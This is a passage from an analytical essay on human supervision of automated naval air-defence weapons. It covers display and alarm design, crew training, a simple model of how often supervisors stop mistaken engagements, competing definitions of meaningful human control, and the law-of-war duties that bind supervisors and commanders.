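Tate and Cooke report a similar problem when an agent made no recommendation. Officers could not tell whether it was still calculating or had none to make, and this affected their trust and awareness. An air defence crew needs to know which is true to decide whether to wait or act.

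For a weapon in automatic mode, a useful display would show the next shot, the time left to stop it, and the rule and evidence behind it. For the friendly jet with the broken transponder, it might read "fires in 9 seconds: low, fast, no IFF reply". The officer could then check the missing IFF reply with Red Crown. Reading a longer explanation would use up the time left to act, so the details should be available on request. The display also has to show which evidence shares a source, or three reasons drawn from one faulty radar will look like three independent confirmations.

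Intelligent Ship included an agent that chose between other agents' conflicting recommendations. That saves the operator work but can hide the disagreement, which is a useful warning. If one program classifies a track as a missile and another does not, the officer with the firing key should know that they disagree.

Alarms involve a similar choice. If one sounds for every doubtful track, the crew will learn to ignore it. If it sounds only when the software gives a label low confidence, it will miss the mistakes made with high confidence, like the one that killed the Tornado's crew. Cooke and Tate suggest adjusting the number of messages to the pace of events and the crew's trust, but the crew has to know what the system isn't showing them. It would be safer to keep the loudest alarms for facts the software can establish, such as a change of mode, a lost identification feed or an imminent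 launch.

Different suppliers also gave the Intelligent Ship agents different screen styles, so an officer using three agents had to keep track of the differences. Kahn and colleagues recommend following a consistent design philosophy and clearly explaining any departure from it to existing users. Suppliers lose some freedom this way, but adopting a common design is much easier at the start than after each has built its own console.

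### Changing the level, and falling back

A navy could also vary the level of automation with the workload. Tate and Cooke suggest that operators might take manual control in peacetime, to stay in practice and learn the system's limits, and hand more over to the system when threats multiply. But someone may lose track of the current level, as the Patriot director near Karbala apparently did. Software that changed the level by itself whenever the crew was busy would do so when they were least likely to notice. A person should therefore confirm the change, or the crew should agree on a clear trigger beforehand, such as the appearance of a second missile.

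In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (July 2026), Babick sets out demands on behalf of the executive officer, a ship's second-in-command. The AI should run entirely on the ship's own hardware, without a satellite link. It should let sailors trace its conclusions back to the data, indicate when it is uncertain, and make its failures obvious to the watch.

Babick, a retired naval officer, would also have the executive officer ask three questions before accepting a tool:

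- What manual process exists if it fails?
- Have the watchstanders trained to work without it?
- Is the knowledge still in the crew, or has it moved into the tool?

He now works for the company EdgeRunner and has experience deploying AI on local hardware, so his first demand fits his line of work. The demand is still sensible, because an enemy can jam a satellite link.

His broader standard is that AI should improve a crew's work without leaving a gap when it is absent. A ship designed for a small crew can't fully meet it. The plan for the Zumwalt gave the air-defence operator the work of two other sailors, who would not be aboard if the software stopped. Tate and Cooke expect that manual fallback may eventually become impossible on some ships, because of its cost and complexity or because there are too few people.

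The US Navy's leaders are pushing towards greater dependence on automation. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) quotes instructions from the chief of naval operations to "embed AI into core naval functions" and stop treating it as experimental. A small crew can still have a manual fallback if it has fewer tasks to do. The navy could decide in advance that, without the automation, the ship will only defend itself and withdraw, and then train the crew to do both by hand.

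### Why supervisors need more expertise

Hawley calls it a myth that operators need less skill when more of the work is automated. Automation handles the routine cases, so people are left with the unusual ones, which they can judge only if they know how the software reaches its conclusions. But automation also removes the routine work that used to build that knowledge.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, cite estimates that a beginner needs 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert in a complex activity. The lower figure is about two years of full-time work. A sailor who practiced four hours a week would need 24 years to reach it. The estimates are rules of thumb for many kinds of skill, but even if they are several times too high, an occasional drill is not enough.

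Crews learn little from quiet hours at a console. Hawley and colleagues distinguish deliberate practice, in which a coach explains why a decision was good or bad, from the loosely supervised exercises they saw in Army units. The Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns objected to letting "crews trained to such a limited standard" operate Patriot.

The Defense Science Board recommended confusing exercises with "unbriefed surprises" to prepare crews for rare events. Hawley and colleagues add that repeating the surprises of 2003 would only teach crews to recognise those. The next surprise may be different, so trainers need to keep inventing new ones. They also cite the Navy's research after the *Vincennes* shootdown. That research took more than ten years and concluded that Aegis crews should practise adapting to unclear situations and train as teams.

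A small crew has little time for any of this. Babick thinks AI could generate practice scenarios without taking a senior sailor off watch, but he accepts that it can't replace working beside experienced people. A navy that has removed many of those people from the ship would have to provide coaches ashore and keep supervisors in the same job for longer. Hawley complained that the Army moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Paying for longer postings and training ashore reduces the savings from a smaller crew.

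### Which weakness to fix

Suppose a supervisor notices a wrong engagement with probability 0.8. Having noticed it, the supervisor judges it correctly with probability 0.7, and having judged it correctly, stops it in time with probability 0.5. The chance of stopping it is:

*0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28*

Out of 100 wrong engagements, the supervisor misses 20, misjudges 24, is too late to stop 28, and stops only the remaining 28. The table shows how the number stopped changes when one step improves and the others stay the same.

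| Step | Success now | Stopped if the step improves by 10 points | Stopped if the step is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 80% | 31.5% | 35% |
| Judging | 70% | 32% | 40% |
| Acting in time | 50% | 33.6% | 56% |

If a ten-point gain is about equally hard to achieve at each step, acting in time is the step most worth improving. Even a supervisor who noticed everything would stop only 35 percent of mistaken shots. The navy could show the intended shot earlier, which would lengthen the veto window. It could also put the firing key within reach or let anyone on watch order a hold, so that less of the window is wasted.

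The steps also affect each other. If pressure to act faster raised the last figure to 0.6 but lowered judgment to 0.6, the total would be 28.8 percent, almost no gain. Warning the crew earlier is better than hurrying them because it could improve both figures.

The calculation leaves out the good shots that the supervisor wrongly stops, which a navy also has to measure.

### Testing the crew and the system together

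Testers could measure how a crew handles errors by planting some in the system. They could label a friendly aircraft as a missile, create a phantom track or remove identification codes, and mix these with many correctly labelled attackers. They should record when someone first doubts a track, what that person decides and when the order takes effect, because a single pass mark would not show which step failed.

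The conditions matter as much as the errors. The crew should be ordinary, several days into a normal watch rotation and short of sleep, with the usual messages and paperwork. Most watches should contain no attack. The errors should come without warning, sometimes during a quiet hour and sometimes among several missiles, and should include kinds the crew has never seen in training. A simulator ashore is the safest place, since a false track on a ship at sea could distract the crew from a real one.

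Such a test would take many watches because errors have to be rare to be realistic. Suppose a new display raised the share of wrong engagements stopped from 28 to 39 percent. Testers would need roughly 275 seeded errors with each display to have a good chance of detecting the difference, according to a standard statistical calculation. At one error per watch, testing both displays would take 550 watches. Testers could compare displays using more frequent errors and save the long, quiet watches for the final design, but crews who expect errors will look harder for them.

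Testing also has to begin early. Hawley found that the military usually leaves serious evaluation until just before a major approval, when a system is nearly complete and there is little time or money to redesign it. If a test then shows that supervisors act too late, designers may no longer be able to change the display.

Software updates make earlier test results less reliable. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports plans to add detection software to existing ships. Even if such software isn't connected to any weapon, it changes what the crew sees and comes to rely on.

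Little of the evidence that would settle these questions is public. None of Intelligent Ship, the drone experiment and the watch station trial reports what share of wrong engagements supervisors stopped. Cooke and Tate recommended forced failures, larger attacks and more realistic data for later tests, but they reported at the end of the project that the experiments still had not used realistic data. Hawley does not say how many errors occurred in Patriot's operational tests, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified.

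The Pentagon requires the military services to certify that operators understand an autonomous weapon, but certification doesn't measure how often those operators would stop a wrong shot. Armed forces may have secret figures on this. An enemy who knew which errors crews usually miss could try to cause those errors, which is a reason to keep the figures from the public but not from the officials who approve the weapon.

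## Does supervision count as meaningful human control?

If a navy tested its crews and found that they stopped 28 of every 100 wrong shots, it would still have to decide whether that was enough. Most people who argue about this use the phrase "meaningful human control", but they disagree about whether a sailor who can override the system has it.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper in which a British campaign group criticised the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 replied that somebody sets a few limits for even the most autonomous weapon, so the promise could mean almost nothing. It proposed three conditions for each individual attack:

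- Information: the operator and planners know the target area, the aim of the mission, the likely effects and why the system has suggested a particular object as a target.
- Action: a person does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

A single attack may include several targets. But Article 36 thinks control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need separate, timely consideration.

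The paper briefly discusses anti-missile guns on ships, such as Phalanx. According to the paper, defenders of these guns argue that the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where and for how long it is switched on. Article 36 neither accepted nor rejected that argument, but complained that British doctrine did not specify how tight those limits had to be.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, developed the idea for diplomats meeting in Geneva. Moyes was Article 36's managing partner. They began with two premises: a machine that uses force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They then listed four things that strengthen control:

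- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the place where it will operate
- timely human action, and a chance to intervene in time
- accountability, for organisations as well as individuals

Their version is looser than Article 36's in one respect. If a weapon works faster than people can, another machine or process may intervene instead, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off on a gun could therefore count towards control. But a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person judges whether the new attack is lawful and then orders it.

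That rule depends on what counts as one attack, and Roff and Moyes admitted that nobody has defined this in practical terms. They feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the term until a single "attack" covered targets scattered over a wide area. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a related confusion, in which some people mean control over the weapon, others mean control over its critical functions, such as choosing targets, and others mean control over each attack. In the first sense, a captain who can switch a gun off controls it, even if nobody aboard judges any of its targets.

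### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on the long philosophical debate about what it takes to control one's own actions. A man acting out of a phobia causes his own behaviour, but he doesn't control it in the way that makes him responsible, because good reasons to act differently have no effect on him. A person using a machine can likewise cause what it does without controlling it in that way. From this they derived two tests, both of which a system must pass to be under meaningful human control.

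The first condition, tracking, is that the people and machines together must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One can check this by imagining the facts changing and asking whether the system's behaviour would change too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would label a husky in snow as a wolf.

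The captain in the earlier illustration wanted to shoot at attackers, but the rule responded to anything low, fast and silent, which included the friendly jet. An image classifier made the same kind of mistake when it labelled a husky a wolf because there was snow in the background.

The second test, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink.

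The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing test. Engineers may know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander may accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because of poor training. In that case nobody passes the test, even though everyone has acted in good faith. Patriot crews were in much the same position in 2003. They were responsible for the shots, but they had learned to trust the system and knew little about its false alarms.

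Neither test requires a person to approve each shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can keep control by choosing carefully when and where to use a weapon. They disagree with Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons who thinks a human must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. They still doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because a commander can follow every procedure without understanding the machine.

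A weapon's use can pass the tests and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the result she wants, has control and is also guilty.

### The case against the supervisor

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks a short veto is close to no control at all. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, reduces Sheridan's ten levels to five and turns them into a standard for weapons:

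| Sharkey's level | Who does what | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if there is time to deliberate |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has a limited time for a veto | Unacceptable |
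| 5 | The program selects and attacks alone | Unacceptable |

He argues from psychology that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Fast thinking is fine for riding a bicycle, but people who rely on it ignore ambiguity, invent intentions, favour whatever someone has just suggested and overlook missing evidence. Slow thinking can correct these faults, but it needs time and attention. A short veto window allows neither, so the supervisor has to rely on fast thinking, which makes them more likely to agree with the machine.

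Sharkey rejects level 3, in which a person approves the computer's recommendation, although many people consider approval the safe alternative to a veto. He cites an experiment by Cummings in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles became significantly less accurate at this level when the computer's recommendation was wrong. This is a good reason to distrust hurried approval but a weaker reason to ban approval altogether, since an officer with three minutes and a second radar can deliberate as well at level 3 as at level 2.

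For *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems, a type of weapon that at least 89 armed forces use, and studied several cases in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft. They concluded that human control had become "meaningless" in two senses: operators could not deliberate at the speed of these systems, and each new automated feature had left them with slightly less to decide. They argued that this small role had come to seem normal and proper over several decades, without open debate.

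They list three things an operator needs in each decision, besides the ability to abort: an understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, an understanding of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of trusting it. They say operators who lack these are unintentionally "set up to fail".

The claim that a small human role has come to seem normal is hard to test because, as Bode and Watts acknowledge, policymakers rarely state it. But the Pentagon has come close to stating it in a directive that exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review, an exemption it widened in 2023. However, the US Army added oversight of firing decisions after the Patriot shootdowns, probably because some people were not content with the operators' role. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical adjustments that did not change the larger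 trend, and the widened exemption suggests they are right.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a further danger, which she called the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash and so protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology and the organisation behind it when something goes wrong, by taking the blame for a result they had little power over.

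The accidents described earlier only partly support this. After the Hornet shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which fits her account. But Central Command saw no need to discipline him, and official reviews also cleared the crew of the *Vincennes* and the battery that shot down the Tornado. Military inquiries, at least, seem as likely to blame nobody as to blame the operator.

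Both outcomes are bad for accountability. They also show a weakness in Article 36's third condition, which an armed force could meet on paper by declaring the sailor at the console responsible. The tracing test is harder to meet this way because it also requires the sailor to understand the machine.

### The case for counting it

Michael Horowitz, who later ran the rewrite of the Pentagon's directive, and Paul Scharre started from existing weapons in a 2015 paper for CNAS, the Washington think tank. They set three conditions for meaningful human control. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to be sure their actions are lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must have done their work well enough for people to control the weapon effectively.

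A close-in gun can meet all three conditions without anyone thinking about each incoming missile. The captain consciously decides to switch it on, knows what it shoots at and has a trained crew.

Beginning with weapons in use makes sense, because a definition that almost no real weapon satisfies gives a navy little guidance. But Bode and Watts think current practice is the problem, and a definition fitted to that practice can't show that they are wrong. Navies have used such guns since 1980, which is evidence that they find the guns useful but not that the sailors watching them have much control.

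Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that nobody knows what meaningful human control is in practice, and looks for it in the whole military process of choosing and attacking targets. Many people contribute to an attack before anyone fires, including intelligence analysts, lawyers and the officers who write the firing rules. Someone who looks only at the final seconds will miss most of the human decisions. On an Aegis ship, for example, the doctrine review board may have debated a firing rule for weeks before the tactical action officer gets ten seconds to veto an engagement under it.

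But with control spread among so many people, the analyst, the lawyer and the watch officer may each assume that somebody else has checked for fishing boats, in which case nobody may have made a decision about them.

Even campaigners for a ban tend not to object to close-in weapons. According to Bode and Watts, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots does not regard Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome as a problem, because they operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions instead of people, and let a human override them. Defenders of guns like Phalanx add that sailors will die if the guns don't fire.

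The danger to the crew is a reason to accept less control, but it doesn't give the captain any. Limiting the gun to a few kinds of target in a small area gives the captain some control, because it lets the captain predict what the gun will do. The override adds very little in the last seconds, because the gun fires faster than even an attentive person can react.

### Certifying the weapon instead

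Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot whose experiments with drone and missile operators appear above, would not require real-time human control for many attacks. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, compares two disasters. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to be there, but the controller talking to the pilots didn't know. In 1999, an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Planners had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away.

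Human pilots controlled the 1994 attack from beginning to end, and they got it wrong under pressure. In 1999 the bomb went where people had sent it. Cummings concludes that the most meaningful control over an offensive weapon is the decision, made in advance, about what to attack and under what conditions. She proposes to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", at two layers:

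- A senior person certifies that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions.
- Rigorous tests show that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances.

In 2019 she thought that a Tomahawk fired at a well-mapped building could pass, but that software for recognising moving or unexpected targets was nowhere near passing. Such software has improved in the seven years since, but under her scheme its makers would still have to prove it. She would also end American weapon manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents caused by their products. This would partly remedy the crumple zone by moving some of the blame from the operator to the company.

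Certification has the advantage of being measurable, but the embassy bombing is an awkward example for it. The mistake happened at the certifying stage, a flawed review failed to catch it, and the bomb accurately hit the wrong building. Someone watching at the end might have had a chance to notice. Cummings replies that such a person is usually overloaded, and that it is clear who is accountable for a planning mistake.

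Judging what counts as "similar circumstances" is also difficult, as Patriot's mistakes among friendly aircraft in 2003 showed. A weapon's certification in empty water would be poor evidence of how it behaves on a ferry route.

### Two cases

In a hypothetical case, a destroyer alone in the open sea receives warning of a missile attack. The captain orders the close-in gun into automatic mode until the attack is over. No friendly ship, helicopter or airliner is within range, and a sailor at the control station can stop the gun.

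In a hypothetical case, an officer and two assistants on a frigate supervise four armed uncrewed vessels guarding a shipping lane. The vessels fire on small boats that approach them at high speed, unless the team vetoes the shot within 15 seconds. Ferries and fishing boats use the same water.

The table applies each test to both. Some verdicts are inferences, because the sources discuss neither case in this form.

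| Test | The gun | The four vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes, if switching it on for this raid counts as starting the attack | Fail: each boat needs separate consideration |
| Roff and Moyes | Passes for one raid | Fail: they go from one attack to the next without an order |
| Tracking | Passes while nothing but a missile can fit its criteria | Fail: speed and course do not reveal intentions |
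| Tracing | Passes if the captain knows its limits and accepts responsibility | Doubtful: knowledge and responsibility may lie with different people |
| Sharkey | Fails: nobody has time to deliberate | Fail, for the same reason |
| Bode and Watts | Fails: nobody can scrutinise its choice in time | Fail, for the same reason |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Doubtful: the team may know too little about each boat |
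| Ekelhof | Probably passes | Doubtful: planners cannot know which boats will come |
| Cummings | Probably passes: no person could do the job as fast | Fail, unless tests show that they identify boats better than people do |

None of the tests clearly passes the vessels. The gun, which is much less likely to kill a bystander, causes most of the disagreement.

Weak human control is also harder to excuse on the vessels, because their supervisors are short of people more than time. A boat that turns towards a vessel from two nautical miles away at 30 knots takes four minutes to arrive. Even if one boat approached each of the four vessels at once, a single officer would have a minute for each boat, enough to look through a camera and try the radio. A longer wait before firing, or a rule that a person must approve each shot, would be quite practical. But the team can't check every boat in advance.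 If each vessel has ten boats nearby and the officer spends 15 seconds on each boat, one round of checks takes ten minutes, in which a fast boat covers five nautical miles.

The crumple zone is a more serious worry here than with the gun. If a vessel fires on a fishing boat, a record will show that the officer had 15 seconds to object and did not, but it may not show that she was watching another vessel's camera feed at the time.

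### Deciding beforehand or at the moment of firing

Writers reach different verdicts on the gun because they disagree about whether a decision made before the attack can count as control over a shot that nobody judges individually. Horowitz and Scharre, Ekelhof, Cummings, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it can. Sharkey requires "active cognitive participation" in the attack itself, and Bode and Watts hold that good design and limits on use can't make up for a supervisor who is unable to question the machine. If they are right, no improvement to the gun would give people meaningful control over it, because it is designed to act before a person can think.

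The argument against Sharkey is stronger in this case. He wants a person to weigh whether the target is legitimate, whether the attack is necessary and whom else it may harm. When a missile is about to hit a ship in empty sea, the captain can answer all three questions in advance, and another minute of thought would add nothing. Sharkey's guidelines don't distinguish between kinds of target, so they apply the same standard to a gun that shoots at missiles and a drone that hunts for people.

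But an earlier decision counts as control only while conditions remain as the captain assumed. Roff and Moyes argue that a commander can predict less as the area gets wider, the time longer and the surroundings more complicated. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the standard useless without further refinement and proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment, which supports a similar conclusion. The gun has to be predictable for a few minutes and within about a mile of the ship, while the vessels have to be predictable for days, among boats whose crews may act unpredictably.

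The verdict on the gun therefore applies to only one way of using it, and can change even when the hardware is the same and a sailor is still watching. Suppose the captain leaves the gun in automatic for a whole patrol, as the Navy reportedly required in combat zones after the attack on the *Stark*. It could then fight off a raid at noon and another at dusk without a new order, which Roff and Moyes forbid. If a friendly ship nearby launches decoys, the gun may shoot at them, as the *Jarrett*'s did, and it fails the tracking test too.

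The captain's control over the gun therefore does not come from the sailor's veto. Without the sailor at the control station in the original case, the gun would still pass most of the tests it passes now. A supervisor is useful mainly because circumstances change. She can notice that a helicopter is returning and take the gun out of automatic several minutes before it arrives. Supervising the conditions in this way allows time for the slow thinking that Sharkey values.

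Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggest putting this into "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would set how much human control each use requires, on a scale adapted from Sharkey's. For example, if a ship's gun fires only at incoming missiles in open sea with no friendly traffic in range, then the power to veto might be enough; otherwise a person would have to approve each engagement. Such rules are difficult to apply because somebody has to notice when the "if" part stops being true, probably while the ship is busy.

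### If the machine were better

If the four vessels' software improved, the tests would disagree about the vessels because of a different premise. Suppose realistic trials showed that the vessels wrongly fired on one civilian boat in every 1,000 engagements, and that human crews in the same situations wrongly fired on three in every 1,000. Cummings thinks we would have an obligation to use autonomous weapons if they proved better than people at such tasks. She values human control as a means of preventing wrongful deaths, and would give it up if something else prevented more of them.

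The law of war forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain, and no formula fixes where "excessive" begins. Article 36 argues that the rule gets its force from people who could break it and choose to comply. In its view, the law itself would change if a machine made the judgement, even if fewer people died.

A navy can't settle this disagreement by running more trials, since both sides could accept the same results. It can at least avoid defending a system with one argument when the system needs the other. A navy that wants a system certified because the machine makes fewer mistakes needs published or independently checked error rates. If it says instead that a human is always in control, it is making a claim about people. However good the software is, that claim is hard to believe when an officer has 15 seconds and four vessels to supervise.

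### Recent arguments about who should be in control

Some recent writers look for control even further from the console. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that an account of human control should include a weapon's designers and the campaign planner who authorises its use in a particular area. The two 2026 papers mentioned earlier, from ARI and the US Army War College Press, also emphasise decisions made before activation.

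Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology, has defined meaningful control strictly, as requiring people to deliberate about a target before every attack. In her chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), she proposes expanding the question of control from military operations to democratic governance. That would include the decision to send a ship somewhere, in which its gun crew may have no say even if they understand their weapon perfectly.

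DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the US Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control for artificial intelligence. The new phrase alone would change little. Officials who now say that a captain exercises "appropriate" judgment by switching on an automatic mode could call the captain's control "meaningful", and Horowitz and Scharre's conditions would support them. The department would also have to specify how long one decision may last, what area it may cover, and what a supervisor must be able to find out before the system fires.

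The wider proposals can add to a supervisor's work but can't replace it near civilian traffic. A legislature can refuse to send armed uncrewed vessels into a fishing ground, and a designer can make them wait for approval before firing. But if the vessels do go there, someone still has to look at each boat before approving an attack on it.

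## What does the law of war require of the supervisor, and what would new rules add?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already binds anyone who uses an automatic weapon. Three of its principles matter most to a supervisor. Distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precaution requires people to take steps before and during an attack to respect the other two principles.

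Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest treaty version of these rules. It counts violence against an adversary as an attack "whether in offence or in defence", so a crew that shoots at an incoming missile is attacking in the legal sense. The missile is a military objective, but the weapon may hit something else that is not, such as an airliner that the software has mistaken for a missile or a ferry behind the target.

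The principles protect a crew's own side much less than they protect civilians. A crew that shoots down a friendly jet by mistake has not normally broken the rule of distinction, which protects civilians. Of the six accidents described earlier, only the *Vincennes* shootdown killed civilians.

### The duty to stop an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol comes closest to describing a supervisor's job. Armed forces must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as a hospital ship does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

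The preceding paragraph of the article applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but this one does not specify whom it binds. It is most naturally read as binding anyone with the power to stop the attack, including a sailor at a console with a working override.

The duty begins only when the problem becomes apparent. If the screen shows a missile and the supervisor has no reason to doubt it, letting the system fire does not breach the duty, even if the target turns out to be an airliner. According to an automatic transcript of a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate made the related point that the law is based on what people expect beforehand and does not require perfect prediction.

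It can be hard to say what a supervisor should have known. On the *Vincennes*, anyone who read the airliner's altitude twice could have seen that it was climbing. It is debatable whether that made the climb apparent to a captain who had less than five minutes and a gun battle to manage.

On its own, this duty would be easier to meet with a poor display, because less would become apparent to the supervisor. Other parts of Article 57 reduce that problem by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations and by requiring planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A navy that knowingly gives its crews a display on which airliners look like missiles may therefore be in breach before the watch begins.

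### Attacks at sea, and states outside the Protocol

Under Article 49(3), the Protocol's detailed rules on attacks apply to any warfare that may affect civilians on land, including an attack from the sea on a target ashore. They do not otherwise change the law of war at sea or in the air. The crew of a destroyer shelling a coast therefore has to follow Article 57(2)(b), and so does the crew of a Patriot battery whose missiles may fall on a town.

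When a destroyer fires at an aircraft over the open sea, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Lawyers usually read this as slightly less demanding than the "feasible" precautions that apply on land.

The *San Remo Manual* of 1994 is an influential restatement of the law of war at sea by lawyers and naval experts, but it is not a treaty. It requires those who "plan, decide upon or execute" an attack to do everything feasible to limit it to military objectives. The word "execute" extends this duty beyond the captain to the crew at the consoles. The manual also calls for cancelling or suspending an attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

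The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind an American crew as a treaty rule. Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, still applies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says customary law includes a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such attacks. The United States does not accept all of the ICRC's conclusions about custom. But the Pentagon's directive, excerpted in Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, requires people who operate autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. An American officer who realises in time that a track is an airliner can't lawfully let the ship fire at it.

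### When the veto lasts a few seconds

The law sets no minimum time for a veto. Precautions have to be feasible, which in practice means possible in the circumstances, so no one is required to make a radio call when there is no time for one. In the earlier fast-missile example, the crew had about 12 seconds at most. The supervisor's legal duty in those seconds is small because the supervisor can find out so little.

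Most of the precautions then have to be taken before the system is activated. A captain who learns where the airliners fly, writes a narrow firing rule and tests it against local traffic has done much of what the law requires. Norway told the UN experts that a decision made before activation can be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess when circumstances change.

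A hypothetical case shows the difference. At 14:00, during a missile alarm, a ship's captain switches a close-in gun to automatic mode, with settings that let it engage slow aircraft. At 14:10, a radio message reports that a civilian rescue helicopter will pass the ship in six minutes. At 14:16, the gun locks on to the helicopter, and the sailor at the control station has two seconds to stop it.

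Those two seconds are almost useless. But the danger became apparent at 14:10, and whoever took the message had six minutes to have the gun switched out of automatic mode or to warn the helicopter away. Somebody would still have to make that decision if a missile were incoming at the same moment, though it would be much harder.

Careful limits can therefore meet the duty only while the facts behind them remain true. Once those facts change, someone has to learn of the change, understand that it affects the weapon and have the authority to act. In a small crew, the person who hears about the helicopter may also be watching the gun and answering messages. If an uncrewed vessel's link is jammed, a supervisor ashore may learn of the helicopter and have no way to suspend the attack. That is a strong legal reason to make a vessel's permission to fire expire after a short time unless a person renews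 it.

### Commanders and weapons reviews

Under the rules on command responsibility in Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, commanders must prevent breaches by the people under them and act against those who commit them. They can be responsible if they had information that should have warned them of a breach and did not take the feasible steps to prevent it.

A gun is not a subordinate in this sense. A captain who activates a reckless firing rule is directly responsible for that decision. Command responsibility matters more when a captain knows that the watch officers never check the software's labels and lets them carry on.

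Neither form of responsibility makes every mistaken shot a crime. The Protocol's gravest offences require a wilful act, so a tired sailor who has only a few seconds to check a label and doesn't notice it is wrong has probably not committed one. The state may still owe compensation for a violation. This difference lies behind one argument for new rules. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the UN expert group, told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some people see gaps in accountability because the law binds states and individuals, not machines.

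Published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard an individual commander has to meet when authorising a strike recommended by AI, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The article describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner country's software has recommended, and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to advise. It suggests a script of five questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. A practised team might answer that question in 90 seconds, but a supervisor with 12 seconds could not, so the people who write the firing rule have to answer it for every track the rule might cover.

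Article 36 of the Protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states to review new weapons and determine whether using them would be illegal in some or all circumstances. For a supervised weapon, reviewers have to decide how much to rely on the supervisor. If a weapon is safe near civilians only because a person can stop it, reviewers need to know how often crews stop it in time.

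A software update can also make an old review obsolete. At a UN meeting in September 2026, the United States and France said states still had to work out how to review modified weapons.

### What the UN experts agreed

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, the group adopted a report by consensus. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", which states could turn into a treaty or something weaker.

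A week later, In den Bosch summarised the elements for diplomats at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and affirm that the law of war applies to it. They require "control and human judgment" so that its use complies with the law, and specify how people exercise both. They also cover accountability and reducing risk from design to use. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly.

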